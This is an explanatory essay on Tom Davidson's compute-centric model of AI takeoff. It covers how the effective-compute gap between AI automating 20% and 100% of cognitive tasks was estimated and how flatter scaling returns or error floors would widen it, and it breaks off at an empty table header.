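# The effective-compute gap between partial and full AI automation, and how flatter scaling would change it

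## Effective compute and the distance from partial to full automation

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being able to do a modest share of human work to practically all of it. Estimates of its length run from months to decades. One way to estimate the length is to work out how much compute (the amount of calculation used to train an AI system) a partly capable system needs, how much a fully capable one needs, and how quickly developers are moving from the smaller amount to the larger. Much of the recent work using this approach builds on Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

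Some writers use "takeoff" for the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson uses it for the earlier period from partial to full automation, and thinks people disagree more about how fast that one will be.

### Compute and scaling

Training a modern AI system means adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the system's outputs fit its training data. These adjustments require arithmetic, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The research group Epoch AI lists about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

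Numbers this large are easier to handle as powers of ten. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. The step from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is a factor of 5,000, or about 3.7 OOMs. Nearly all the arithmetic below uses the fact that multiplying factors means adding their OOMs.

A scaling law is a regular relation between the compute that goes into a system and how well the system performs. Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 50 on an exam, one trained with 10²⁴ scores 60, and one trained with 10²⁵ scores 70. Each tenfold increase in compute, or order of magnitude (OOM), adds ten points, so each further ten points takes ten times as much compute as the last. If the pattern holds, a score of 90, which no model has reached yet, should take 10²⁷ FLOP. The ten points per OOM are the returns to compute, the slope of the capability curve. Real curves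 are messier, and no single exam covers everything people do for a living, but the basic reasoning is the same.

### Effective compute

Raw FLOP are a poor yardstick over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. Davidson handles this by converting everything into the FLOP of a fixed year. If a FLOP spent with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten FLOP spent with 2020 algorithms (Davidson's illustration), then a 2025 run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. The converted figure is effective compute, and it has three factors:

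effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means how many times more efficient algorithms are than those of 2020. FLOP per dollar reflects the price and quality of chips, and the dollars are what a developer spends on compute for the largest training run.

Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates in orders of magnitude (OOMs) add. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give round numbers for the decade before the report. Rising spending contributed about 0.5 OOMs a year (3.2-fold growth), cheaper compute about 0.1 (1.26-fold), and better algorithms about 0.4 (2.5-fold), for a total of roughly 1 OOM, or tenfold growth, a year.

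Davidson's model nonetheless started from slower growth than this, which has proved too cautious. Alexander, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of the model, reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold, and attributes the gap mostly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. *Takeoff speeds update*, a forum post that reruns the model on Epoch AI's data, puts growth at about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in the original. The two accounts disagree on the original rate, but in OOMs they imply that effective compute has been growing roughly two to three times as fast as forecast.

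### The two edges of the gap

The training requirement for a given capability is the effective compute needed to train an AI that has it. Davidson makes this concrete by asking how much compute the experts of 2020 would need to train such an AI if they had two to five years to experiment with that compute and design a training run. The best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, which Davidson calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 10³² FLOP for AI that can do 20% of them. The gap, which Davidson calls the "effective FLOP gap", is the ratio between these two requirements, measured in OOMs. The 20% system is the start point and the 100% system is the end point.

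A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely, or that the human brain does, so the term covers a good deal of manual work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding each movement. When calculating percentages of cognitive tasks, the full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the share of all 2020 pay that people earned while doing it. If 0.1% of all pay that year went to time spent proofreading, then proofreading makes up 0.1% of cognitive tasks, however many documents it involved.

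In Davidson's sense, AI can *readily perform* a task if organisations could profitably do the engineering and rearrange their workflows to use it, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. For example, a system that could draft good discharge letters for a hospital, but only after the hospital spent three years rebuilding its records, does not qualify.

To *readily automate* a task, an AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires. An AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost nothing if the world's chips could run only one copy. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones before it can replace them at email. The effective-compute gap compares training requirements, so it concerns the ability to perform tasks, whereas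 takeoff time runs from the date when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks to the date when it could readily automate 100%. Davidson finds that a shortage of chips for running trained models rarely holds automation back, so the distinction usually matters little. One reason is the low price of computing power. A common estimate of the brain's processing is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and at the time of the report a chip delivering a tenth of that rented for about a dollar an hour, so matching the brain's processing would cost about ten dollars an hour.

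Both definitions use the word "could", so they describe what AI is capable of. Even if firms and regulators kept AI out of most workplaces, the world might still pass the end point.

Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary" but argues that much lower or higher ones would be worse. AI could reach 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, that reveal little about AI in general. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so the measurement would start too late. Twenty per cent also has a convenient economic meaning. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to pay for labour, so automating a fifth of that labour is worth about $10 trillion a year. Still, the choice matters because starting at 10% would widen the gap and lengthen the takeoff, even with the same technology improving at the same rate.

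### Water over a landscape

Davidson uses a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec to show what the gap measures. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) imagined a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He compared advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding this landscape. Moravec wrote that the flood had driven out human calculators and record clerks half a century earlier, and that by 1998 it had reached the foothills.

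Davidson makes the area of each patch of land proportional to the 2020 economic value of the tasks on it. More effective compute raises the water. A fifth of the land is submerged at the start point and all of it at the end point. The gap is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute needed to raise the water from the first level to the second.

The size of the effective-compute gap between partial and full automation depends on how difficulty varies across valuable tasks and on how much AI capability improves with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If most valuable work is about equally hard for AI, nearly all of it becomes automatable at once. If a few important tasks are much harder, capability still has to improve a lot after AI can do the first fifth of the work. Forecasters who estimate the gap make assumptions about both factors, even when they give only a single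 number.

### Distance divided by speed

With the gap in OOMs and the growth of effective compute in OOMs per year, takeoff time follows by division:

takeoff time ≈ gap ÷ speed of crossing

The speed is the sum of the growth rates of software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, averaged over the years it takes to cross the gap. The equation is approximate because it leaves out the need for enough chips to run the trained AI.

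The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with deliberately simple figures. In it, AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and some weaker system requires 10³⁰, a gap of 6 OOMs. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and software each grow at 40%. These rates are continuously compounded, so they add up to 110%. Effective compute therefore triples every year (e^1.1 is about 3), a gain of a little under 0.5 OOMs. Crossing the 6 OOMs takes about 13 years.

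Davidson's actual estimate of the gap is smaller, about 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The median takeoff time is about three years, rather than the eight it would take to cross 4 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs per year. The time is shorter largely because the Full Takeoff Model, the economic simulation that produced it, has AI that has automated part of AI research speed up progress across the rest of the gap.

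### The biological anchors report

The idea of measuring the compute a capability requires in 2020 FLOP comes from Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to predict when someone would train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Epoch AI describes the method as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress. If compute is the bottleneck, a forecaster can ask when there will be enough of it, which is easier to answer than when machines will become intelligent.

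How much is enough? Cotra looked for hints in biology, hence "anchors". Most of the weight went on a family of estimates that begin with the human brain and assume that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed thinking. The cost of training such a model is then

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is that computation per second of thinking and P is the number of parameters, which Cotra put at around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The expression K·P^α is a scaling law for data, giving the number of learning episodes a model of that size needs. H is the length of one episode in seconds of thinking, and Cotra named it the effective horizon length: how much a model must process, on average, before it becomes clear whether a small change to it was an improvement. Predicting the next word in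 a sentence has a short horizon, since the right answer arrives at once. Learning to run a company might have a horizon of years.

The horizon length, H, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, with the median requirement ranging from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to about 10³⁸ for long ones. A year contains some 30 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from a second to a year adds 7.5 OOMs by itself. Other anchors were based on the size of the genome, a human lifetime of learning, and the computation that evolution performed in producing brains. Weighing all the anchors, Cotra arrived at a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson added one OOM, on the grounds that doing every cognitive task is a higher bar than transforming the economy, which gives the 10³⁶ figure.

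Cotra's calculation had a single threshold. Her report suggested that short-horizon models could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour, but its forecast did not depend on when that happened. Davidson added a second threshold, at 20%, and interpolated the levels between the two, as the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains. This leaves a gap in which AI below the higher threshold can start to affect how quickly developers reach it.

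Davidson's model also inherits Cotra's assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. It then treats every later discovery as reducing the amount needed. If no amount of 2020-style training could have produced AI able to do all cognitive tasks, full automation has no position on the effective-compute scale and the gap is undefined. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raised this objection to Cotra's work, giving reasons why even 2022 architectures might not scale to AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, similarly objected that a paradigm change would invalidate the calculation before its predicted date for AGI arrived.

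Alexander's 2026 retrospective finds that no such upset has occurred. Scaling laws have mostly held, and "effective FLOP" has remained a workable measure of improvements in technique. The one recent deviation came around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and Alexander judges it too small to invalidate the framework. This is decent evidence that the scale works over the range AI has covered so far, but weaker evidence that it extends to the end point, which on Davidson's best guess is still many OOMs beyond the largest training runs.

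Even if it does extend that far, the position of the end point and its distance from the start point still depend on how much capability each OOM adds. In the invented exam, going from 50 to 90 took four OOMs at ten points each, and would take eight at five points each. How would the gap and the length of takeoff change if each OOM of effective compute adds less capability than Davidson assumed?

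## How the estimate of four orders of magnitude was reached

When Davidson wrote, nobody had trained an AI at either edge of the gap, so the gap could not be measured directly. The estimate of 4 OOMs comes from eight kinds of indirect evidence, ranging from language-model benchmarks to the relation between brain size and IQ. Davidson gave each a weight from 1 to 5 and called the conclusions very tentative.

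Lower returns to compute would change only some of this evidence. How much the estimate of four orders of magnitude should change depends on how much of it was based on observing AI systems improve with scale.

### Limits on the size of the gap

The largest training run of mid-2022, for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM could not do a fifth of all cognitive work, so the gap must start above that figure. Davidson's median guess for the end point is 10³⁶ FLOP, so the gap can be at most 12 OOMs, or 11.5 before rounding. (Davidson's summary gives 7.5, which looks like a slip, since it cites the same two figures.) The bound is tighter if AGI is easier to train. If 10³⁰ FLOP were enough, the gap would have to fit within the 5.5 OOMs between PaLM and AGI. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives this constraint the maximum weight of 5.

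The start point is probably well above PaLM, too. After reading scaling papers and experimenting with GPT-2 and GPT-3, Davidson judged that even 300 times PaLM's compute, about 10²⁷ FLOP, would not reach 20%, and that 10²⁸ probably wouldn't either. With AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap is therefore at most 8 or 9 OOMs.

A rough calculation based on revenue gives a similar answer. AI's yearly contribution to the economy was doubling about every two years, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew by about 1 OOM, so each OOM corresponded to one doubling. If the systems of 2022 could already have added $500 billion a year, and this counts as 1% of cognitive tasks, then reaching 20% takes a little over four more doublings. Four OOMs above PaLM is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The doubling time comes from published estimates of the AI market, and Davidson admits not knowing how reliable they are or how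 they were made. The limits of 2022 systems get a weight of 3.

### What AI systems gain from scale

The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks to larger amounts of compute. Models reach 90% on the easiest benchmark with much less compute than on the hardest, and this difference is a small-scale version of the gap between partial and full automation. Excluding the benchmark on which models did worst, the difference was about 4 orders of magnitude when Finnveden extended the scores along straight lines and 5 along S-shaped curves.

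Davidson adjusted this figure in three steps. The first, dropping a text-completion test that closely resembled GPT's own training, brought it to 4 OOMs. The second subtracted 1 OOM to account for Chinchilla, a 2022 model with which DeepMind showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data. Scaling the model and data together gets more capability from the same compute, so the same improvement should take fewer OOMs. The third added 2 OOMs, a guess at how much more varied real work is than benchmarks, which people choose to be hard but not hopeless for current models. The result is about 5 OOMs.

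Davidson also estimated the gap from progress on language-based tasks. GPT-3's training run used about 100 times the compute of GPT-2's, with algorithms perhaps three times as efficient, for a difference of 2.5 OOMs in effective compute. His "extremely rough sense" was that two jumps of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of language-based tasks to performing all of them. That makes 5 OOMs, or 4 after another allowance for better scaling laws. He was wary of this comparison, partly because people may be bad at noticing differences in intelligence between systems much less intelligent than they are. Scores on large collections of benchmark questions seemed broadly consistent with it, since they rose by about 10–40% with 2 more OOMs of training compute.

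The comparison with people is firmer in Go. The best player in the world is about 2,800 Elo rating points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of training compute added 300–700 points to the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, so crossing the human range took four to nine doublings, or 1–3 OOMs. But most amateurs in that range could never earn a living at Go. If the range starts just below professional level instead, it spans 1,400 points, and crossing it took 0.5–1.5 OOMs.

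The measurements within a domain were 4 OOMs for language and about 1 for Go. Davidson still took 4 as a soft minimum and 5 as the best guess, because an AI that has crossed the human range in one domain may not have started on another. Gains within a domain get a weight of 3. Differences between domains, a broader category that includes the benchmark comparison, get a weight of 4.

### Training costs

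That broader category also covers reasons why some work is harder for AI to learn than other work. Some fields have few examples to learn from, some answers are almost impossible to check, and some tasks, like driving, demand far more reliability than drafting an email.

To show how large such differences can get, Davidson compares GPT-1 with AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II. The two models were about the same size, with 117 million and 139 million parameters respectively. But AlphaStar learned largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and its training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 10¹⁹ for GPT-1. If AI can learn some jobs only through training like AlphaStar's, those jobs could require 4 OOMs more training compute than jobs that a language model of the same size can do. This difference might add to the spread among language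 tasks, which is why Davidson considers a gap of 8 OOMs plausible.

Part of AlphaStar's extra training compute probably reflects its longer horizon, in Cotra's sense. If the 20% system needed only one-second horizons and AGI needed year-long ones, the difference would account for 7.5 OOMs of the gap. Davidson expected a less extreme difference, such as from ten seconds to a month, which gives about 5 OOMs. He gave horizon length a weight of only 2 because he was unsure how useful the concept is and whether the 20% system's horizon would be very different from AGI's.

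### Brains

Comparing human and chimpanzee brains gives a smaller estimate. A human brain has about three times as many neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) as a chimpanzee's. Davidson allows another factor of three for better mental "software", which makes the total improvement roughly tenfold. If training compute rises with the square of model size, as it does under Chinchilla's rule of growing data and model together, the step from chimp to human takes 2 OOMs of compute. If training compute rises in line with the computation a brain does while growing up, the step takes about 1 OOM. The gap is therefore 1–2 OOMs if the step from chimp to human is enough to cross it.

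Davidson does not find it crazy to think that a rat could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks if evolution had selected it for office work. On that assumption, the same methods give 4–6 OOMs, but he finds the chimp comparison more plausible. His best guess from the animal evidence is 3 OOMs, and he gives that evidence a weight of 2.

For differences among people, he starts from studies relating brain volume to IQ and infers that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 points. A tenfold increase in size equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add roughly 110 points. A model ten times as large takes 100 times as much compute to train. If the same relationship holds for AI models, 2 OOMs of compute would cover the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155, which looks like enough to go from performing under 20% of tasks to performing all of them.

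Other assumptions shrink the gap further. People with larger brains do not get longer childhoods, so perhaps training compute should grow only tenfold, which would make the gap 1 OOM. Using a range from IQ 70 to 125 would halve that to 0.5 OOMs.

Davidson raises the best guess back to 2–3 OOMs because AI's abilities are uneven. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. AI with similarly narrow strengths could start doing valuable work while still much worse than people at everything else, which puts the start point earlier and widens the gap. Davidson gives this evidence a weight of 3.

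### The trouble with automating part of a job

Giving a presentation involves reading up on the subject, planning, writing, checking for errors and speaking. An AI that can write a presentation from a plan is useful only if someone supplies a plan in the right format. If arranging this is more trouble than it is worth, people will keep doing the whole job themselves until AI can do nearly all of it.

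The *Takeoff speeds report* has a toy example with 100 basic tasks. Every job needs 90 of them, and firms find partial automation practical only once AI can do 80 of a job's 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, a typical job reaches that threshold when AI can do about 89 of the 100. AI seems to have little effect on work until near that point, when nearly every job becomes automatable at about the same time. The report also cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found in 2018 that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of them in only a few, and that firms usually had to redesign jobs to benefit.

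This argument, which has a weight of 4, supports a lower estimate but doesn't give a specific number. The definition of "readily perform" strengthens it, since a task counts only if firms could rearrange their work within a year. Firms could rearrange a great deal over several decades, but in Davidson's model even a large gap takes under 20 years to cross.

### From eight pieces of evidence to one number

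The table gives the conclusions and weights from the *Takeoff speeds report*. The last column shows which of them depend on how much AI systems gain from more compute.

| Evidence | Implied gap | Weight | Rests on AI's returns to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | At most 12 OOMs if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP | 5 | No |
| Limits of 2022 systems | At most 8–9 OOMs if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP | 3 | Yes |
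| Horizon length | Over 5 OOMs | 2 (more if AGI takes more compute) | No |
| Differences between domains | Over 3 OOMs, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 | Benchmarks yes, AlphaStar comparison no |
| Gains within a domain | Over 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 | No |
| Human brains and IQ | Best guess 2–3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 | No |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller | 4 | No |

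Davidson got to 4 OOMs partly by adjusting these figures and taking their weighted average. The adjustments cannot have mattered much, because the five rows with a central figure average 4.2 OOMs if horizon length is taken as 5 and human brains as 2.5.

The average falls between two clusters of estimates, one around 5 OOMs from evidence about AI training and one around 2 or 3 from evidence about brains. Davidson similarly writes that a gap below 2 OOMs seems inconsistent with how AI abilities have scaled, and that one well above 5 seems inconsistent with how intelligence varies with brain size.

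The estimate of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) assumes no particular training requirement for AGI. If AGI takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, Davidson's best guess falls to 2–3 OOMs, because that leaves little room between the systems of 2022 and AGI. If it takes 10³⁸ FLOP or more, his guess rises to 5–6 OOMs. A requirement that high suggests that some tasks need very long horizons or compute-intensive trial and error, while training with less compute would still be good enough for a lot of valuable work.

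The same link affects the Full Takeoff Model when Davidson runs it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. He discards draws in which AI would already be automating more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This tends to remove draws that combine a large gap with an easily trained AGI, and the median gap in the remaining runs is 3.3 OOMs.

### What lower returns would do to the estimate

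Suppose that AI systems gain half as much from each OOM as Davidson assumed. The number of OOMs between easy and hard benchmarks then doubles, as does the number needed for two improvements the size of GPT-3's. If the table's two rows about domains go from 5 OOMs to 10 and the others stay the same, the weighted average rises from 4.2 to 6.7. This slightly overstates the change, since AlphaStar's training compute would be the same. The estimate rises by 60% rather than doubling because the rows about horizon length and brains make up half of the weight in the average.

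A larger revision could be justified. The brain figures apply to AI only if enlarging a model helps about as much as enlarging a brain, and disappointing returns would be evidence against this. Without the two brain rows, the average starts at 5 OOMs and rises to almost 9. Davidson also subtracted one OOM from both the benchmark and the GPT figures because he expected scaling to become more efficient. Someone who expects the opposite should add those OOMs back.

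But a gap of 9 OOMs does not fit between a start point above 10²⁸ FLOP and an end point of 10³⁶. Lower returns also raise the start point. If each doubling of AI's economic value took two OOMs instead of one, the economic calculation would put the 20% mark at around 10³³ FLOP, only 3 OOMs short of AGI. A flatter curve would therefore narrow the gap if the end point stayed at 10³⁶. It would widen the gap only if it raised the requirement for AGI by more than the requirement for the 20% system.

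Davidson's method does not automatically raise the requirement for AGI when a forecaster lowers the returns to scaling. The 10³⁶ figure rests on Cotra's biological anchors, which disappointing benchmark scores do not change, so the forecaster has to decide separately whether to raise it.

### A reviewer's case for a larger gap

Averaging the evidence may have been a mistake. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work argues that several of these figures are lower bounds, and that lower bounds should be combined by taking the highest. If one method shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, then the gap is at least 5 OOMs, not 3.5. The table the reviewer saw apparently listed the benchmark evidence as a point estimate of about 4 OOMs. The published table gives a minimum of 3 and a separate best guess of 5, which partly answers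 the objection.

The reviewer also doubts that progress within a single domain is relevant at all, because the gap depends on the distance between the easiest valuable task for AI and the hardest. AI had already passed the best humans in many domains before it had got started in others, so the width of the human range at Go is weak evidence of that distance. This objection seems right, but the weighted average is still about 4 OOMs without the within-domain row.

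The estimate depends more on whether different sources of difficulty add up. The reviewer calculates that over 8 OOMs could separate the easiest language task from the hardest reinforcement-learning task if reinforcement-learning tasks vary in difficulty by 4 OOMs, as language tasks do, and also require 4 OOMs more compute to begin with. That range matters only if the economy needs work at both extremes.

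The reviewer accepts the comparison between brains and IQ as a lower bound on the gap, possibly a very loose one. People with low IQs can still do some paid work, and there is a continuum of more demanding work above that. But all human minds share the same basic design, and other primates' minds have roughly that design too, so a scaled-up chimp brain should catch up with humans at almost everything at about the same time. AI has a different design and will probably overtake people at many jobs long before the last one.

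The reviewer also has a technical objection that would, by contrast, lower the human figure from 2 OOMs to 1. The IQ calculation assumes that a larger brain also receives proportionally more training data. There is some support for this across species, since animals with more neurons in the cortex take longer to develop. Great apes, with 7.5–9 billion, grasp that hidden objects still exist at about five months, and humans, with some 16 billion, at about eight. The reviewer knows of no such evidence within a species, and dropping the assumption produces the lower figure. This makes no difference to someone who takes the highest lower bound.

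Overall, the reviewer thinks Davidson probably underestimated the gap. But the reviewer also sees a good chance of a faster takeoff than Davidson's model predicts, because a new technique, such as a better way of getting models to reason step by step, might bring full automation within the decade, however large the gap had seemed.

### Kokotajlo's smaller gap

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who gave Davidson feedback on the report, preferred a gap of 2 OOMs. After the report's release, he suggested running the Full Takeoff Model with a training requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, his own median from two years earlier, and cutting the gap from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. Those settings put the start point at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

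This disagreement about the gap is mostly a disagreement about the end point. Davidson estimates a gap of 2–3 OOMs for a requirement of 10³⁰, and Kokotajlo's start point is still above the 10²⁷ that Davidson considered the bare minimum. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view of how much compute AGI takes can accept Davidson's reading of the evidence and still estimate a gap half as large.

### The gap in Epoch AI's GATE model

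Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), uses a larger gap. It defines the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest existing training run and full automation. *GATE* puts the largest run at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the requirement for full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP, 10.8 OOMs apart. The default fraction of 0.55 gives a gap of about 6 OOMs, and the recommended range of 0.4 to 0.8 gives 4.3–8.6 OOMs.

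The developers write that they have "only weak evidence" for this fraction, and their derivation is consistent with that. They start from studies predicting that much automation will become possible over the next decade. They estimate that, on current trends, compute will grow by 5 OOMs in a decade, to about 10^30.5, which leaves a gap of 6 of the 11 OOMs. The low end of the range reflects some AI researchers' view that capabilities will improve rapidly with a small increase in compute. If 2 OOMs could take AI from insignificance to automating half of the economy, 4 would be enough to automate all of it, which is about 0.4 of the distance. The high end assumes that noticeable automation is only 2 OOMs away, which leaves 9 of the 11.

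This is weaker support for Davidson's estimate than it looks. One of the automation forecasts *GATE* relies on is Davidson's, and its requirement for AGI comes from Cotra. The 5 OOMs per decade also seem to cover only physical compute, although *GATE* uses effective compute. Recent checks of Davidson's model found that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a decade would add 10 OOMs and leave a gap of less than one OOM. Epoch AI recommends using *GATE* to study the general dynamics of automation, and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

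The model is still useful for its explicit formula linking compute to automation. Write C for effective training compute, including an allowance for letting models reason longer, T for the amount needed for full automation, Δ for the gap in OOMs, and f₀ for the share of tasks that machines can already do. With logarithms to base 10, the share that AI can automate is

f(C) = f₀, when C is below T/10^Δ

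f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T/10^Δ)] / Δ, when C is between T/10^Δ and T

f(C) = 1, when C is above T

On a chart with OOMs along the bottom, this is a flat line, then a straight ramp, then another flat line. The default for f₀ is 10%, based partly on past automation and partly on the world's spending on computing. With a gap of 6 OOMs, extra compute automates nothing new until 10^30.5 FLOP. Each OOM after that adds 15 percentage points, so the share reaches 55% at 10^33.5 and 100% at 10^36.5. The ramp passes 20% about two-thirds of an OOM after it begins, so the gap as Davidson defines it, from 20% to 100%, is about 5.3 OOMs, not 6. His own figures imply a steeper average climb of 20 points per OOM (80 points over 4 OOMs).

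Epoch AI does not specify which tasks lie where on the ramp, so no part of it corresponds to a particular job. The ramp's steepness is (1 − f₀)/Δ. In this model the gap and the returns to compute are the same parameter, so halving the returns doubles the gap.

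## How a flatter capability curve widens the gap

*GATE* is not the only model in which halving the returns doubles the gap. The same happens with any measure of capability that rises by a fixed amount with each OOM. To see why, write C for effective compute and S for a capability score:

S = a + b × log₁₀ C

The slope b is the returns to compute, in points per OOM, and a is a constant that sets the height of the line. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks once its score reaches S₂₀, and all of them once it reaches S₁₀₀. Solving for compute gives log₁₀ C = (S − a)/b, and the gap is the difference between the two edges:

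gap = (S₁₀₀ − a)/b − (S₂₀ − a)/b = (S₁₀₀ − S₂₀)/b

The constant cancels, so the gap depends only on the slope and the number of points between the edges. In the invented exam, the edges are 40 points apart, so the gap is 4 OOMs if each OOM adds ten points and 8 OOMs if each adds five.

This assumes a constant slope. If the slope halves midway, the first 20 points take 2 OOMs and the other 20 take 4, for a total of 6. A sharp drop near the end can widen the gap almost as much as a moderate drop throughout. If each OOM adds ten points until four are left, and then adds one, the first 36 points take 3.6 OOMs and the last four take 4, for a total of 7.6.

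Averaging the slope over the 40 points would hide this, because the average of 9.1 points per OOM suggests a gap of only 4.4 OOMs. The gap depends instead on the average number of OOMs per point, 1/b, and each of the last four points takes ten times as many OOMs as each earlier one. The gap can therefore be very wide even if returns are good over most of the crossing.

The score also has to track the ability to do paid work. An exam's curve flattens once models answer nearly all of its questions correctly, but that flattening is weak evidence of how much more compute they would need to run a warehouse.

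### Errors instead of scores

A score out of 100 cannot rise in a straight line forever. Another common assumption is that the error rate E falls as a power of compute:

E = K × C^(−α)

Here K is a constant and α measures the returns to compute. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 0.30/α OOMs (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30). That is 3 OOMs, a factor of 1,000, when α = 0.1, and 6 OOMs, a factor of a million, when α = 0.05.

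On this curve, each additional OOM adds less accuracy even though α never changes. With α = 0.1, a model that gets 40% of questions wrong gains 20 percentage points from the next 3 OOMs, 10 from the 3 after that, and 5 from the 3 after that. A power law predicts these shrinking gains, but someone who expected a straight line would conclude that scaling was falling short. A forecaster should widen the estimated gap only if the curve is flatter than the one used for the original estimate.

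The gap is now the number of OOMs needed to get from the error rate at the start point, E₂₀, to the error rate at the end point, E₁₀₀:

gap = log₁₀(E₂₀/E₁₀₀)/α

For example, suppose AI can do a fifth of tasks when it fails 20% of the time on some broad test, and all of them when it fails 8% of the time. (These error rates are invented to match Davidson's estimate of the gap.) Going from a fifth of tasks to all of them then requires errors to fall by a factor of 2.5, which takes 4 OOMs of effective compute with α = 0.1 and 8 OOMs with α = 0.05. Halving α doubles the gap, just as halving the slope does on a straight line.

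### When errors stop falling

The situation is worse if some errors never go away. Let F be an error floor, a rate that more compute can approach but never get below:

E = F + K × C^(−α)

gap = log₁₀[(E₂₀ − F)/(E₁₀₀ − F)]/α

With an error floor, compute reduces only the part of the error above the floor. For α = 0.1 and the same two error rates, 20% and 8%, a floor of 4% widens the gap from 4 OOMs to 6. A floor of 6% widens it to 8.5 OOMs, and a floor of 7% to 11. At a floor of 8% the gap is infinite, because the error rate approaches the required level but never reaches it.

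This would be hard to predict. The table compares the original curve with two flatter ones, all starting from a 20% error rate.

| OOMs past the start point | α = 0.1, no floor | α = 0.05, no floor | α = 0.1, floor of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 17.8% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 8.0% | 9.9% |

Over the first 4 OOMs, the two flatter curves stay within about a third of a percentage point of each other, which is less than the noise in many benchmarks. But only one of them ever reaches full automation, after 8 OOMs. Extrapolating from the early part of a flatter curve can therefore show that the gap is wider than expected, but not whether it is finite.

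Developers deciding whether to pay for the next OOM would face the same ambiguity. *GATE* has an optional module in which investors are unsure how compute translates into automation and update their beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects this kind of uncertainty to reduce investment, so the gap would also take longer to cross.

A floor blocks automation only if it applies to AI but not to people, for instance because people learn something on the job that never appears in training data. If 3% of an exam's answer key is wrong, even a perfect model loses those marks, but this doesn't affect its work. If a patient's notes leave out the crucial symptom, a human doctor would probably miss the diagnosis too. People make mistakes in every job, so AI doesn't have to be flawless to automate a task.

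A new training method might remove such a floor, but the effective-compute scale cannot represent that well because it treats a better algorithm as a multiplier on compute. If the old algorithm could never get below 8%, no amount of compute would let it match a new algorithm that gets to 5%. This is a concrete version of the objection that 2020 algorithms might never have reached AGI at any scale. An infinite gap also does not imply an endless takeoff, since full automation could come soon after the discovery that removes the floor.

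### Where on the curve returns fall

So far the start point has stayed fixed, but it moves too if returns fall before AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks. Suppose the largest training run stands at 10³⁰ effective FLOP, and the original curve puts the start point at 10³² and full automation at 10³⁶, Davidson's best guesses. The effect of halving the slope depends on when the slope halves and whether it stays that way.

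| What happens to the slope | Start point | End point | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
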